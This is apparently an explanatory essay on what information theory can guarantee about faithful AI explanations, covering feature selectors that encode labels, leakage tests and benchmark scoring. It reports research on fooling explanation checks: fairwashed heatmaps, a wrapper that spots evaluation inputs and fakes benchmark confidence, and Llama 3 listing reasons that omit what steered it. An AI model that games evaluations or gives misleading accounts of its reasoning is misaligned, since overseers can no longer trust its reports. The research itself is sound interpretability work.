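# What information theory can and cannot guarantee about the faithfulness of AI explanations

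## What would it mean to guarantee that an explanation is faithful?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a system produced a particular output. Much of its work concerns classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of sorting photographs into boats and islands. A neural network that does this turns pixel values into an answer through a very large number of multiplications and additions, and nobody can read the reasons for the answer off that arithmetic. An explanation method offers a shorter account, which for images is usually a heatmap, or saliency map. This is a copy of the photograph that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. If the network answers "boat" and the heatmap highlights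 the mast, a viewer will conclude that the mast was the reason.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents what the output depended on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. The mast heatmap is plausible whatever the network did. If the network answered "boat" because of a strip of water along the bottom edge, that heatmap is unfaithful. A heatmap of the water would be faithful, though it would look like a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it.

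Human ratings of explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because anyone able to judge whether a heatmap matches the network's reasons would already understand the network. Checking whether explanations help users make better decisions doesn't help much either, since unfaithful explanations can do that too. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose "explanation" highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasons. Since researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, they use proxies for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different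 assumptions and can give different results.

People use explanations for fairly ordinary practical purposes, and an unfaithful one misleads them about why the model produced its output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, a developer looking for the cause of an error, and American lenders, who must by law give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision.

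### Heatmaps with no test of success

Many heatmaps start from the gradient, which measures for each pixel how fast the network's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Two other popular methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on inputs near the one being explained. SHAP divides the score among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. A feature here is a part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, together with its value.

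These methods are heuristics. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, object that the inventors of several popular methods designed their algorithms without first defining a correct result. The paper that introduced LIME, for instance, does not define which features LIME should highlight, so there is no standard for judging whether its output is wrong.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, showed how much room this leaves for manipulation. They assume that real images lie on a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible pixel patterns. Training fixes the network's behaviour along that surface, but most of the gradient's components lie in directions that lead off it, where training leaves the behaviour free. They proved that for any classifier and almost any choice of gradient heatmaps,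 there is a second classifier that agrees with the first on all the data and produces those heatmaps.

In a lending example from Anders and colleagues, a simple model scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank then adds a third feature, tax paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. The expression 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add a thousand times that expression to the score without changing any decision. The weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, which makes gender look almost irrelevant in the explanation. In their image experiments, they trained networks whose heatmaps took the shape of the number 42, which reduced accuracy by about 0.2 percent. The new heatmap is still a correct gradient of the new network, but it mostly describes how the network would respond to images that never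 occur.

An attacker can also alter the photograph instead of the network. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, did this to CLIP, a widely used family of models that match images to text. In one of their examples, the model still recognises a bench after an imperceptible change to the image, but the heatmap shifts towards the ground. On the ImageNet photograph collection, the most strongly highlighted regions before and after the attack overlapped by only 0.45 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 means identical, while predicted probabilities moved by at most 0.004. The attack was much weaker on another collection, Flickr30k, where the overlap stayed between 0.73 and 0.87.

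Researchers have ways to catch a bad explanation method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it, and cites one such check, in which researchers randomly scramble the network's weights and run the explanation method again. If the explanation stays the same, it explained nothing about the network. But passing such a check is weak evidence, because an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), theorems about methods of this kind exist only for simple decision functions. Wäldchen and colleagues, among others, set out to fill this gap with a statement that an explanation has succeeded.

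### Information, in bits

Such a statement needs a number to be about, and one line of research takes the number from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about it. For a label Y that takes the value y with probability p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

and the unit is the bit. An even choice between boat and island has an entropy of 1 bit. A label that everyone knows in advance has an entropy of zero.

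Suppose that half the photographs show boats, that half of the boats have a visible mast, and that no island photograph contains one.

| | Boat | Island | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mast visible | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| No mast visible | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Before anyone looks for a mast, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. In the quarter of photographs with a mast, the label is certainly "boat" and no uncertainty remains. In the other three quarters, one photograph in three shows a boat, and the uncertainty is −⅓ log₂ ⅓ − ⅔ log₂ ⅔, or about 0.918 bits. Conditional entropy is the average of what remains. Writing Z for whether a mast is visible,

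H(Y | Z) = 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.918 ≈ 0.689 bits.

Mutual information is the drop from one figure to the other:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z) ≈ 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits.

The result is low for a feature that settles the question whenever it appears because only a quarter of the photographs contain a mast, and the average runs over all of them. Wäldchen and colleagues compute the drop only for photographs that contain a given feature, which for the mast is the full bit, and then average over the features that their system selects. Both figures are called mutual information, so a claim in bits is hard to interpret without knowing what was averaged. With unequal classes, a single feature can leave a viewer less certain than before, which makes the figure for that feature negative. Mutual information between two variables, by contrast, is never negative and is zero only when they are independent, according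 to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. It is also symmetric, so learning whether a mast is present reduces uncertainty about the label, on average, by as much as learning the label reduces uncertainty about the mast.

The mutual information I(Y; Z) cannot exceed H(Y), because the uncertainty that remains about Y once Z is known cannot fall below zero. For a label with K classes, H(Y) is at most log₂ K, which it reaches when all the classes are equally likely. This maximum is 1 bit for boats and islands, 3.32 bits for the ten digits, and just under 10 bits for the thousand classes of ImageNet-1k. A small colour photograph takes up more than a million bits in raw form, but neither the whole photograph nor any part of it can provide more than about 10 bits about which of those thousand classes it belongs to. Two quite different patches of the same photograph may therefore both reach the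 limit, and mutual information then gives no reason to prefer either, even if the network used only one of them.

The other basic fact is the data processing inequality. If f is any calculation that works on X alone, then

I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Processing X cannot add information about Y. Cropping or blurring the photograph can lose information about the label but cannot add any, and neither can the network's output, which is computed from the photograph. A reversible step also loses nothing. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) uses this data processing inequality in both directions. Once the context of a time series is known, subtracting the part that the context determines is reversible, so the remainder shares exactly as much information with the explanation as the full series did. By the same argument, an encrypted photograph contains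 all the information in the original. Mutual information does not measure how hard that information is to extract, which is a drawback when judging explanations that people are supposed to read.

### Information about what?

One of the two variables is the highlighted pixels. The other can be the photograph's true label, the model's output, or something inside the model. Papers differ on this, sometimes without much comment. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a bound that concerns the true label, whereas *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) selects the features that are most informative about the model's output. The difference matters most when the model is wrong. If the model calls an island a boat, the pixels that identify the island are very informative about the true label but don't explain the model's answer.

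Choosing the output as the target does not by itself make the explanation faithful. Suppose that every boat in the table with a visible mast also flies a flag, and that no other photograph contains a flag. The network detects only masts, and outputs "boat" if it finds one and "island" if it does not. The flag then carries 0.311 bits about the true label, the same as the mast, and 0.811 bits about the network's output, which is the output's entire entropy. But painting over every flag would not change any of the network's outputs.

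This happens with real data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a linear model trained on 25,535 participants in an American health survey to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Shapley values that respect the correlations in the data still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it varies along with the features in the model. Shapley values that break those correlations gave it none.

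They think both versions are useful. The version that breaks correlations worked far better for people who were refused a loan and want to know what to change, because changing the features it ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. In a simulated search for the 40 genes out of 1,000 that drive the response to a drug, the version that respects correlations found more of the right genes. But someone searching for genes mainly wants to learn about the world, whereas faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, is about the model.

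Conversely, a model can give weight to a feature that, on its own, carries no information about the label or the model's output. Haufe and colleagues consider a target Y and two features, where X₂ is noise independent of Y and X₁ equals Y − X₂. The best linear model adds the two features with equal weight, which cancels the noise and recovers Y exactly. Haufe and colleagues call a feature like X₂ a suppressor and suggest that lighting or weather may play this role in photographs. Whether the model "uses" X₂ depends on what one holds fixed. Changing the X₂ input while keeping X₁ fixed changes the output, but when X₂ changes in the world, X₁ shifts to compensate and the output stays the same. The two features together determine Y completely, and a score that considers one feature at a time will miss this.

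An explanation may also need to be faithful to the model's inner workings. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two networks can give identical answers on every input but compute them quite differently, one from robust features and the other from a brittle shortcut. No quantity that depends only on inputs and outputs can distinguish two such networks.

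Researchers who look inside a network often train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a concept from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures the mutual information between the activations and the concept, and that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. To find out whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene by deleting or replacing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

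### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee of the kind this research seeks has four parts: a quantity, a bound on it, the assumptions under which the bound holds, and a way to measure whatever the bound depends on. In Wäldchen and colleagues' system, the quantity is the mutual information between the selected features and the true class, and the theorem sets a lower bound on it. The assumptions concern how well the system's components play against one another and how unevenly features cluster in the data. The bound depends on two error rates that can be measured on test data: how often honestly chosen features fail to lead a classifier to the right class, and how often an adversary's choice of features leads it to a wrong one.

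A correct guarantee can still be of little use because of a weakness in any of the four. A proof that the features carry at least 0.05 bits, where 1 bit is available, is nearly useless. If nobody can check an assumption, the user can't know whether the guarantee applies. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which extends the approach from pixels to concepts detected in an image, explicitly counts its explanations as faithful only if both error rates are small and several constants that describe the data and the adversary stay within bounds.

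Its use of "faithful" is also narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's, since it concerns information about the true class. This difference matters less in these systems, because the final classifier receives only the selected features and must base its answer on them. For an ordinary network that receives the whole photograph, a bound on information about the true class would not show what the network relied on.

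The quantity need not be information about a class label. Many papers test whether the selected features are sufficient, meaning that they alone leave little uncertainty about the output, or necessary, meaning that without them the rest of the input no longer determines the output. Shanklin and colleagues show that published tests of this kind can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The boat example suggests how this can happen. The mast is sufficient, since the network's answer follows from it alone. It is also necessary to the network, which switches its answer to "island" when the mast is painted over. But an observer who knows that masts and flags go together can still work out the original answer from the flag, and by that standard the mast is not necessary, even though the network looked at nothing else.

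## Does high mutual information show that the selected features matter?

The most direct way to build an explanation out of mutual information is to search for the features that have the most of it. Chen and colleagues did this in *Learning to Explain*, and their method goes by the name L2X. They start from a trained model that gives probabilities for the possible outputs Y on each input X. A second neural network, the selector, receives the same input and picks a set S of k features from it, where the user fixes k in advance. If X_S stands for the selected features, L2X looks for the selector that achieves

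max I(X_S; Y).

The selector can pick different words in every film review, or different patches in every photograph.

Chen and colleagues prove that the ideal selector picks, for each input x, the set S with the smallest value of

E[ log₂ 1/P(Y | x_S) | x ],

where the average runs over the outputs that the model considers possible for x. An efficient code spends log₂(1/p) bits on announcing an outcome that it expects with probability p. The formula is therefore the average length of a message announcing the output, when the code relies only on the selected features. Suppose a network gives a photograph a 90 percent chance of showing a boat. One patch, taken alone, would suggest "boat" with probability 0.8, and another patch with probability 0.5. A code built on the first patch needs 0.9 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.2), or about 0.52 bits. A code built on the other needs a full bit, so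 the selector should show the 0.8 patch. Even the whole photograph would only bring the length down to 0.47 bits.

For a realistic model, nobody can compute P(Y | x_S) exactly, because that means averaging the model's output over everything the hidden features might have been. There are also far too many sets to try. A 400-word review contains more than 10¹⁹ sets of ten words. L2X therefore trains another network, the predictor, to guess the output from the selected features alone. If Q is the probability that the predictor gives, then

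I(X_S; Y) = H(Y) + E[log₂ P(Y | X_S)] ≥ H(Y) + E[log₂ Q(Y | X_S)].

The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Here it gives E[log(Q/P)] ≤ log E[Q/P] = log 1 = 0, so using the wrong probabilities Q cannot raise the average log probability. Equality holds when Q and P agree. Any predictor therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, called a variational lower bound. If the ten digits are equally common and a predictor always gives the right digit a probability of one half, the bound is 3.32 − 1 = 2.32 bits.

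H(Y) does not depend on the selector, so L2X only has to increase the average of log Q, which it does by training the selector and the predictor together with gradient ascent. Gradients can't pass through an all-or-nothing choice of features, so during training the selector produces random weights between 0 and 1, most of them close to 0, and multiplies the features by them. After training, the selector ranks the features of a new input in a single pass and shows the top k.

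The early results looked good. Chen and colleagues used L2X to pick ten words from each film review. Given only those words, the original model produced the same classification as it did for the full review 90.8 percent of the time. A model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s gave its original answer 95.8 percent of the time when it received only four of each image's 49 patches.

### Reading a digit from one pixel

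In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X on all ten digits of MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, and let it select only one pixel per image. Its predictor classified 96.0 percent of the images correctly, compared with 97.8 percent for a network that received all 784 pixels.

No single pixel of a handwritten digit contains that much information. But the selector receives the entire image, and the objective doesn't stop it from recognising the digit itself and encoding the answer in the position of the pixel it picks. Since the two networks train together, the predictor learns which digit a position stands for.

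Such a code is easy to write by hand. The selector picks the first pixel of the top row if the image shows a 0, the second if it shows a 1, and so on up to the tenth for a 9. Suppose these pixels are black in every image and the predictor can tell a selected black pixel from a hidden one. The value of the selected pixel then carries 0 bits about the digit. If the digits are equally common, the pixel's position carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, which is enough to identify the digit. By the standard of mutual information, this explanation is perfect, and selecting the strokes that form the digit could not score higher.

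Jethani and colleagues prove that such training rewards signaling the class through the choice of features. Their Lemma 1 covers methods that penalize each selected feature rather than fixing the number of features in advance, such as INVASE, which Jinsung Yoon and colleagues published in 2019. If the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best possible solution selects at most one feature per input. With 784 pixels, there are 785 ways to select at most one, including selecting none. That is enough to transmit 9.6 bits, and the predictor needs only 3.32 to identify one of ten digits. Selecting at most one pixel therefore allows perfect prediction, and selecting more raises the penalty without improving the prediction. If the input leaves some doubt about the class, each selection can instead stand for a list of probabilities, such as "70 percent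 a 3, 30 percent an 8".

The lemma describes the best solution, which training does not always find. To measure how informative the selected pixels' values were, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, an independent predictor that had no opportunity to learn the code.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
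| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy falls almost to the level of guessing. INVASE does less badly, apparently because it optimised its objective poorly and selected much the same pixels for every digit. A better optimiser would remove that protection. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy dropped from 75 percent to 54 percent under the same test. Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X, discussed below, as a repair.

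The same paper describes a failure that is harder to spot than a black pixel in the corner, which a radiologist would at least find odd. Some features matter only because they determine which other features matter, and Jethani and colleagues call these control-flow features. In their example, a patient with chest pain has a test for troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If the level is abnormal, cardiac imaging is the best guide to the patient's risk of death, while if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the relevant image, then show only the image. The predictor loses nothing, because the choice of image already indicates whether the level was abnormal. Showing the troponin as well would add a feature without improving the prediction, so the best solution omits it. Lemma 2 proves that this always happens when the branches (here,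 normal and abnormal troponin) use different sets of features.

In three synthetic datasets, an eleventh feature decided which of the other ten mattered, so it was relevant for every input. L2X selected it for 24 to 62 percent of inputs, and INVASE for 38 to 47 percent. When an explanation omits this feature, all the features it includes can still be relevant, so a reader has no reason to suspect that something is missing.

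### What the choice of features gives away

The variational bound is still a correct theorem about what the predictor receives, but that includes the positions of the selected features as well as their values. The chain rule for mutual information splits the total into two parts:

I(S, X_S; Y) = I(S; Y) + I(X_S; Y | S).

In the corner-pixel code, all 3.32 bits come from which pixel is chosen, not from its value. The coding argument for L2X uses P(Y | x_S), the probability of the output Y among all inputs that contain the values x_S. But a jointly trained predictor receives only values that the selector chose, so it learns the probability of Y given both the values and the fact that the selector chose them. The eighth pixel of the top row stands for the digit 7. Its value alone gives 7 a probability of 0.1, but the selector's choice of that pixel raises the probability to 1.

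Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned this gap into a definition. Let E_v equal 1 when the selector chooses the set v. An explanation is encoding if there is a positive probability that it shows values a, at positions v, for which

P(Y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(Y | x_v = a).

An explanation encodes only if the values it shows leave some doubt about whether the selector would have picked them, and learning that it did pick them changes the odds of the label. An explanation that always shows the same features can't encode, because there is nothing to learn from its choice. In one of Puli and colleagues' examples, a selector shows the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour when it isn't. Neither feature has anything to do with pneumonia, but the explanation predicts the diagnosis as well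 as the full medical record does.

A selector can meet this definition without seeming dishonest. In the boat photographs of the previous section, half of the boats had a visible mast and none of the islands did. A selector might show the mast if there is one and a patch of sky otherwise. If the sky looks the same over boats and islands, a patch of sky alone leaves the probability of a boat at one half. But a viewer who knows how the selector works can infer that the photograph has no mast, and only a third of the photographs without a mast show boats. The explanation is encoding because the selector's choice of what to show depends on parts of the image that it does not show.

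Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, arrive at nearly the same condition and call its violation label leakage. They add a stricter condition that also rules out feature leakage, which occurs when a selector's choice changes the probabilities of the hidden features, given the displayed values. Their example has two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a label that is their sum.

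| The two features | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | First feature: 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | Second feature: 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Second feature: 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Each display corresponds to exactly one row, so anyone who knows the rule can always recover both features and the label, although the selector shows only three of the eight values in the table.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector is free of both kinds of leakage exactly when its probability of choosing a set depends only on the values in that set. If the selector must show exactly one feature, and the features' values can occur in any combination, this means that its choice can't depend on the input. The probability of showing each feature may depend only on that feature's value, and the probabilities must add up to one for every input. If only the value of feature 1 changes, the probabilities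 of showing the other features stay the same, so the probability of showing feature 1 must stay the same too. The same argument applies to every other feature. This rules out searching a photograph for its most telling patch and showing only that patch, which is roughly what people want from a heatmap.

Their own method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), works within this restriction. It reveals features in steps and never hides one again. Each step depends only on the values already revealed, so SUWR chooses the first feature by the same rule for every input. To test other methods, they used a toy problem with ten binary features, where they could calculate the best accuracy possible without leakage for any number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and another method, TabNet, all beat that limit, which is only possible with leakage. TabNet predicted perfectly from two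 features. SUWR came close to the limit without exceeding it.

On small images of clothing, SUWR correctly classified a pair of trousers from two patches of nine pixels each, and a bag from four patches, one of them empty. Because the method has no leakage, its predictions relied only on these patches. This is a strong form of faithfulness, but as with Wäldchen and colleagues' system, it depends on the predictor receiving only the selected features.

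### Explanations that beat the full input

SHAP, LIME and many other methods explain one class at a time, for example by listing the features that count towards "this patient will return to hospital". Researchers who evaluate them sometimes ask for the explanation of the true class, so the label helps to choose the features. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proves that the selected features can then predict the label better, on average, than the complete input does. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which covers only calculations on the input alone, because the selection also uses the label.

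For example, suppose that half of all patients have a disease, and that two independent tests for it are each right 75% of the time. When the tests agree, they are right with probability 0.9. When they disagree, the odds are even. For a doctor who sees both tests, the average uncertainty about the diagnosis, measured as log loss, is about 0.67 bits. Now suppose that an explanation method with access to the true diagnosis shows the doctor only one test, choosing a correct one whenever it can. A doctor who takes that test at face value gives the true diagnosis a probability of 0.75 in fifteen cases out of sixteen, and 0.25 in the remaining case, where both tests are wrong. The average log loss falls to about 0.51 bits, even though the doctor sees one test instead of two, because the method leaves out evidence against the right diagnosis.

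Unlike the corner-pixel code, leaving out a feature can mislead even a predictor that has no information about how the features were chosen. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a hospital note contains the phrase "denies chest pain", and leaving out "denies" could raise the patient's apparent risk of readmission from 55 to 80 percent.

Jethani and colleagues looked for this effect in heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. On all three, many of the methods that explain the true class scored higher with a subset of the features than with all of them. Some of that gain could come from error in the predictor used for scoring, which may be more accurate with fewer features. They could estimate this error because they also ran methods that do not use the label, for which they had proved that no such gain is possible on average. Those methods also scored slightly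 higher than the full input in two cases, but by a smaller margin, so leakage probably accounts for most of the gain.

Explaining the model's predicted class instead of the true class removes the gain on average, because the prediction depends only on the input. The explanation can still mislead in individual cases. A clinician who reads only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes may see mostly evidence that the patient will die, even though the model put the risk of death at 52 percent.

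### Scoring with an independent predictor

EVAL-X, the independent predictor in the digit experiment, is the simplest defence against encoding. Jethani and colleagues train it on inputs with features hidden at random, half of them on average. Because the hiding is random, which features are missing is unrelated to the label, and the predictor can learn only from the values. In the ideal case it learns P(Y | x_v) for every set v. One network may not learn all of these distributions well, so on each synthetic dataset they compared it with 2,048 separate networks, one for every subset of the eleven features. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores but mostly ranked the explanation methods in the same order. The older practice of retraining a predictor on each method's own selections doesn't help, because the new predictor can learn the code too.

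REAL-X uses the same idea during training. Its predictor learns from inputs with randomly hidden features, and its selector must then choose features useful to that predictor. In the digit experiment, this raised accuracy under EVAL-X to 86.7 percent. On the synthetic datasets with a control-flow feature, REAL-X selected that feature every time but also included a few more irrelevant ones. Radiologists preferred its selections on the chest X-rays.

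But REAL-X only stops the predictor from using a code. The selector still receives the whole input and can base its choice on features that it doesn't show. Puli and colleagues give an example with three random bits, a, b and c. The label copies a if c is 1 and b if c is 0, with 90% accuracy in both cases. One selector shows whichever of a and b is relevant and never shows c. A predictor that ignores how the bit was selected gives a 0.7 probability that the label matches it, because any given bit is relevant only half the time. But this selector always shows the relevant bit, so the label matches it with probability 0.9. The average log loss is about 0.64 bits, compared with 0.88 for always showing a and 1 for always showing c. EVAL-X therefore scores the encoding explanation above either non-encoding one.

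Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. In this example, such an explanation would show c along with the relevant bit. But users generally limit the number of features to keep explanations readable. The highest score may then be unattainable, and the best remaining explanation may encode. In one task, a colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When Puli and colleagues restricted REAL-X to one patch per image, it showed the relevant animal and omitted the colour on the entire dataset. This is consistent with its perfect record in the earlier experiments, where it could select as many features as it needed.

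### Gaming the benchmarks

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) set out to raise explanation scores without improving any explanations. One of their schemes takes the label a classifier gives a film review and highlights the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. It uses no other information about the classifier. EVAL-X predicted the true label 83.7 percent of the time from ten highlighted words and 92.4 percent of the time from a hundred, compared with 92.5 percent for the classifier itself. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than ten percent as a sign of encoding, so the scheme passes their test.

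A good EVAL-X score has some basis here, since words that usually appear in favourable reviews do carry information about whether a review is favourable. But any two classifiers that reached the same verdict would get the same highlights, however differently they worked, so the score can't establish that the classifier based its verdict on those words.

Another scheme attacks EVAL-X more directly by trying single words from the review until one makes EVAL-X predict the desired label. With access to EVAL-X, this matches the classifier's accuracy exactly. Hsia and colleagues also made the scheme work without access by training four imitations of EVAL-X and combining their votes, although they generally needed longer highlights to stay clear of the threshold.

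Hsia and colleagues also gamed ERASER, a widely used benchmark for text explanations. It measures how confident a model remains when it receives only the highlighted words, and how far its confidence falls when those words are removed. Both tests use incomplete texts that are easy to tell apart from real ones. Hsia and colleagues wrapped the model in a program that detects which kind of text it receives. The program passes real reviews to the original model, so their predictions and explanations stay the same, but it reports full confidence for the highlighted words alone and none for the remaining words. On a film-review dataset, this raised the combined score for randomly chosen highlights from −0.05 to 0.77, where the maximum is 1. Without the wrapper, the best explanation method, LIME, scored 0.37. As with the manipulated heatmaps of Anders and colleagues, the trick relies on inputs that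 never occur in practice.

### Penalising the encoded information

If the trouble is that the choice of features carries information about the label, one can try to measure that information and subtract it. Puli and colleagues do this with a score called STRIPE-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × E[ I(E_v; Y | x_v = a) ].

The term in brackets is the information that the selector's choice provides about the label once the values are known. It is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, a large enough α gives the non-encoding one the better score. Explanations that encode only a little require a larger α. They used α = 20 throughout, which was enough to separate the examples they had constructed. A larger α also magnifies any error in estimating the penalty, so a non-encoding explanation can score very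 badly.

A non-encoding explanation can never score below −H(Y), the score of a predictor that knows only how common each class is. For two equally common classes, this is −0.69 nats (natural-logarithm units, in which one bit is 0.69). A lower score therefore indicates encoding, if the estimates are accurate. In the animal-picture task, the explanation that showed the relevant animal but not the colour scored −0.87. An explanation that always showed the bottom right patch scored −0.61, so STRIPE-X ranks it higher, even though that patch doesn't affect the label for half of the colours. A non-encoding explanation doesn't hide what drove the selection, but it can still be nearly useless. Someone who wants to see the picture that decided the label might reasonably prefer the encoding explanation.

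Puli and colleagues also tested explanations by a language model, Llama 3. They gave it short artificial reviews containing one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film, followed by a closing sentence that either changed nothing or told the reader to swap the adjectives. The prompt asked the model to judge the sentiment and list every word it had relied on. Its explanations scored −2.78, well below the threshold. For more than 70 percent of the reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the closing sentence that determined which adjective that was. When the day was "resplendent" and the film "hollow", it listed "hollow". When only the closing sentence changed, it listed "resplendent" instead, so that sentence must have affected the selection. This is the same problem as in the troponin example, but it arose without joint training. Because the reviews followed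 a template built to contain a control-flow feature, the 70 percent figure is not an estimate of how often language models leave out such features in ordinary text.

### Filling the gaps with random values

The most recent repair goes back to training the selector and predictor together. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, trace much of the leakage to the fixed value, usually zero, that replaces a hidden feature. A run of zeros is easy to recognise, so it can serve as a signal. Their system instead mixes each feature with a value drawn at random from the range that the feature takes across the dataset:

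z = m × x + (1 − m) × random value,

where m lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the feature the selector keeps. The predictor receives z and can't easily tell a real value from a substitute. Since m varies smoothly, gradients can pass straight through.

They tested this on "switch features", which are similar to Jethani and colleagues' control-flow features. They prove that under the usual training objective, a selector can leave out, for at least half of all inputs, a switch that splits the data evenly without losing any accuracy, because a zero can stand for one of the switch's two settings. In experiments, INVASE identified the switch for about 51 percent of inputs and L2X for about 58 percent. Hide&Seek had a median of 100 percent, and stayed above 99 percent when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9. It also ran in five seconds, compared with well over an hour for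 INVASE. It did less well on real credit-card data with artificial labels, where 28 to 39 percent of the features it selected in the tasks with a switch were irrelevant.

Ellinson and colleagues describe REAL-X, too, as free of leakage, which conflicts with the findings of both Oosterhuis and colleagues and Puli and colleagues. Ellinson and colleagues' leakage test covers only switch features, where REAL-X also scored 100 percent, so it would miss other kinds of leakage.

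They claim a guarantee only for an idealised version of Hide&Seek, which keeps or replaces each feature entirely and draws the replacements from the exact distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones. They argue that leakage is then impossible because the altered inputs follow the same distribution as real ones. But the distributions are sure to match only if the selector's choice depends solely on the features it keeps, which is the same condition that Oosterhuis and colleagues give. Imagine 21 fair coins, where the label is the result of the first. A selector keeps only those of the other twenty that match the label, and the remaining coins, including the first, are tossed again. On average, three quarters of the twenty then match the label, and a majority vote among them recovers it about 99 percent of the time, even though their original tosses were independent of it. A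 penalty on the number of features would rule this out, since keeping only the first coin uses fewer features and always recovers the label. The penalty gives less protection where a faithful explanation needs many features.

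## Can sufficiency and necessity be bounded, and do they agree?

An explanation that always names the same features, such as the same four columns of every loan application, can't encode the answer. This makes a fixed set the simplest case in which to define sufficiency and necessity. Let X be the whole input, X_S the features in the set S, and X_rest all the others. The sufficiency gap is the information about Y that the selected features lack:

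I(Y; X | X_S) = H(Y | X_S) − H(Y | X).

The necessity of the set is the information about Y that disappears along with it:

I(Y; X_S | X_rest) = H(Y | X_rest) − H(Y | X).

A good explanation has a small sufficiency gap and a large necessity. Both formulas subtract H(Y | X), the uncertainty about Y that remains when the whole input is known. If Y is the true label, this is the ambiguity of the task, which nobody knows exactly. If Y is the output of a deterministic network, H(Y | X) is zero, so the sufficiency gap is H(Y | X_S) and the necessity is H(Y | X_rest).

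The necessity of S therefore equals the sufficiency gap of the remaining features. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses probabilities instead of bits, and its definitions have the same symmetry. The chance that redrawing the features in S changes a prediction is one minus the chance that the remaining features preserve it. But S can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient, because S and the remaining features may both be sufficient or both be insufficient.

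### Duplicates and exclusive-or

Two examples show how far the measures can diverge. In the first, X₁ is a fair coin toss, and X₂ and Y are copies of it. In the second, X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin tosses, and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match.

| | Duplicates | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| Information in X₁ alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Sufficiency gap of X₁ | 0 bits | 1 bit |
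| Necessity of X₁ | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Sufficiency gap of both | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Necessity of both | 1 bit | 1 bit |

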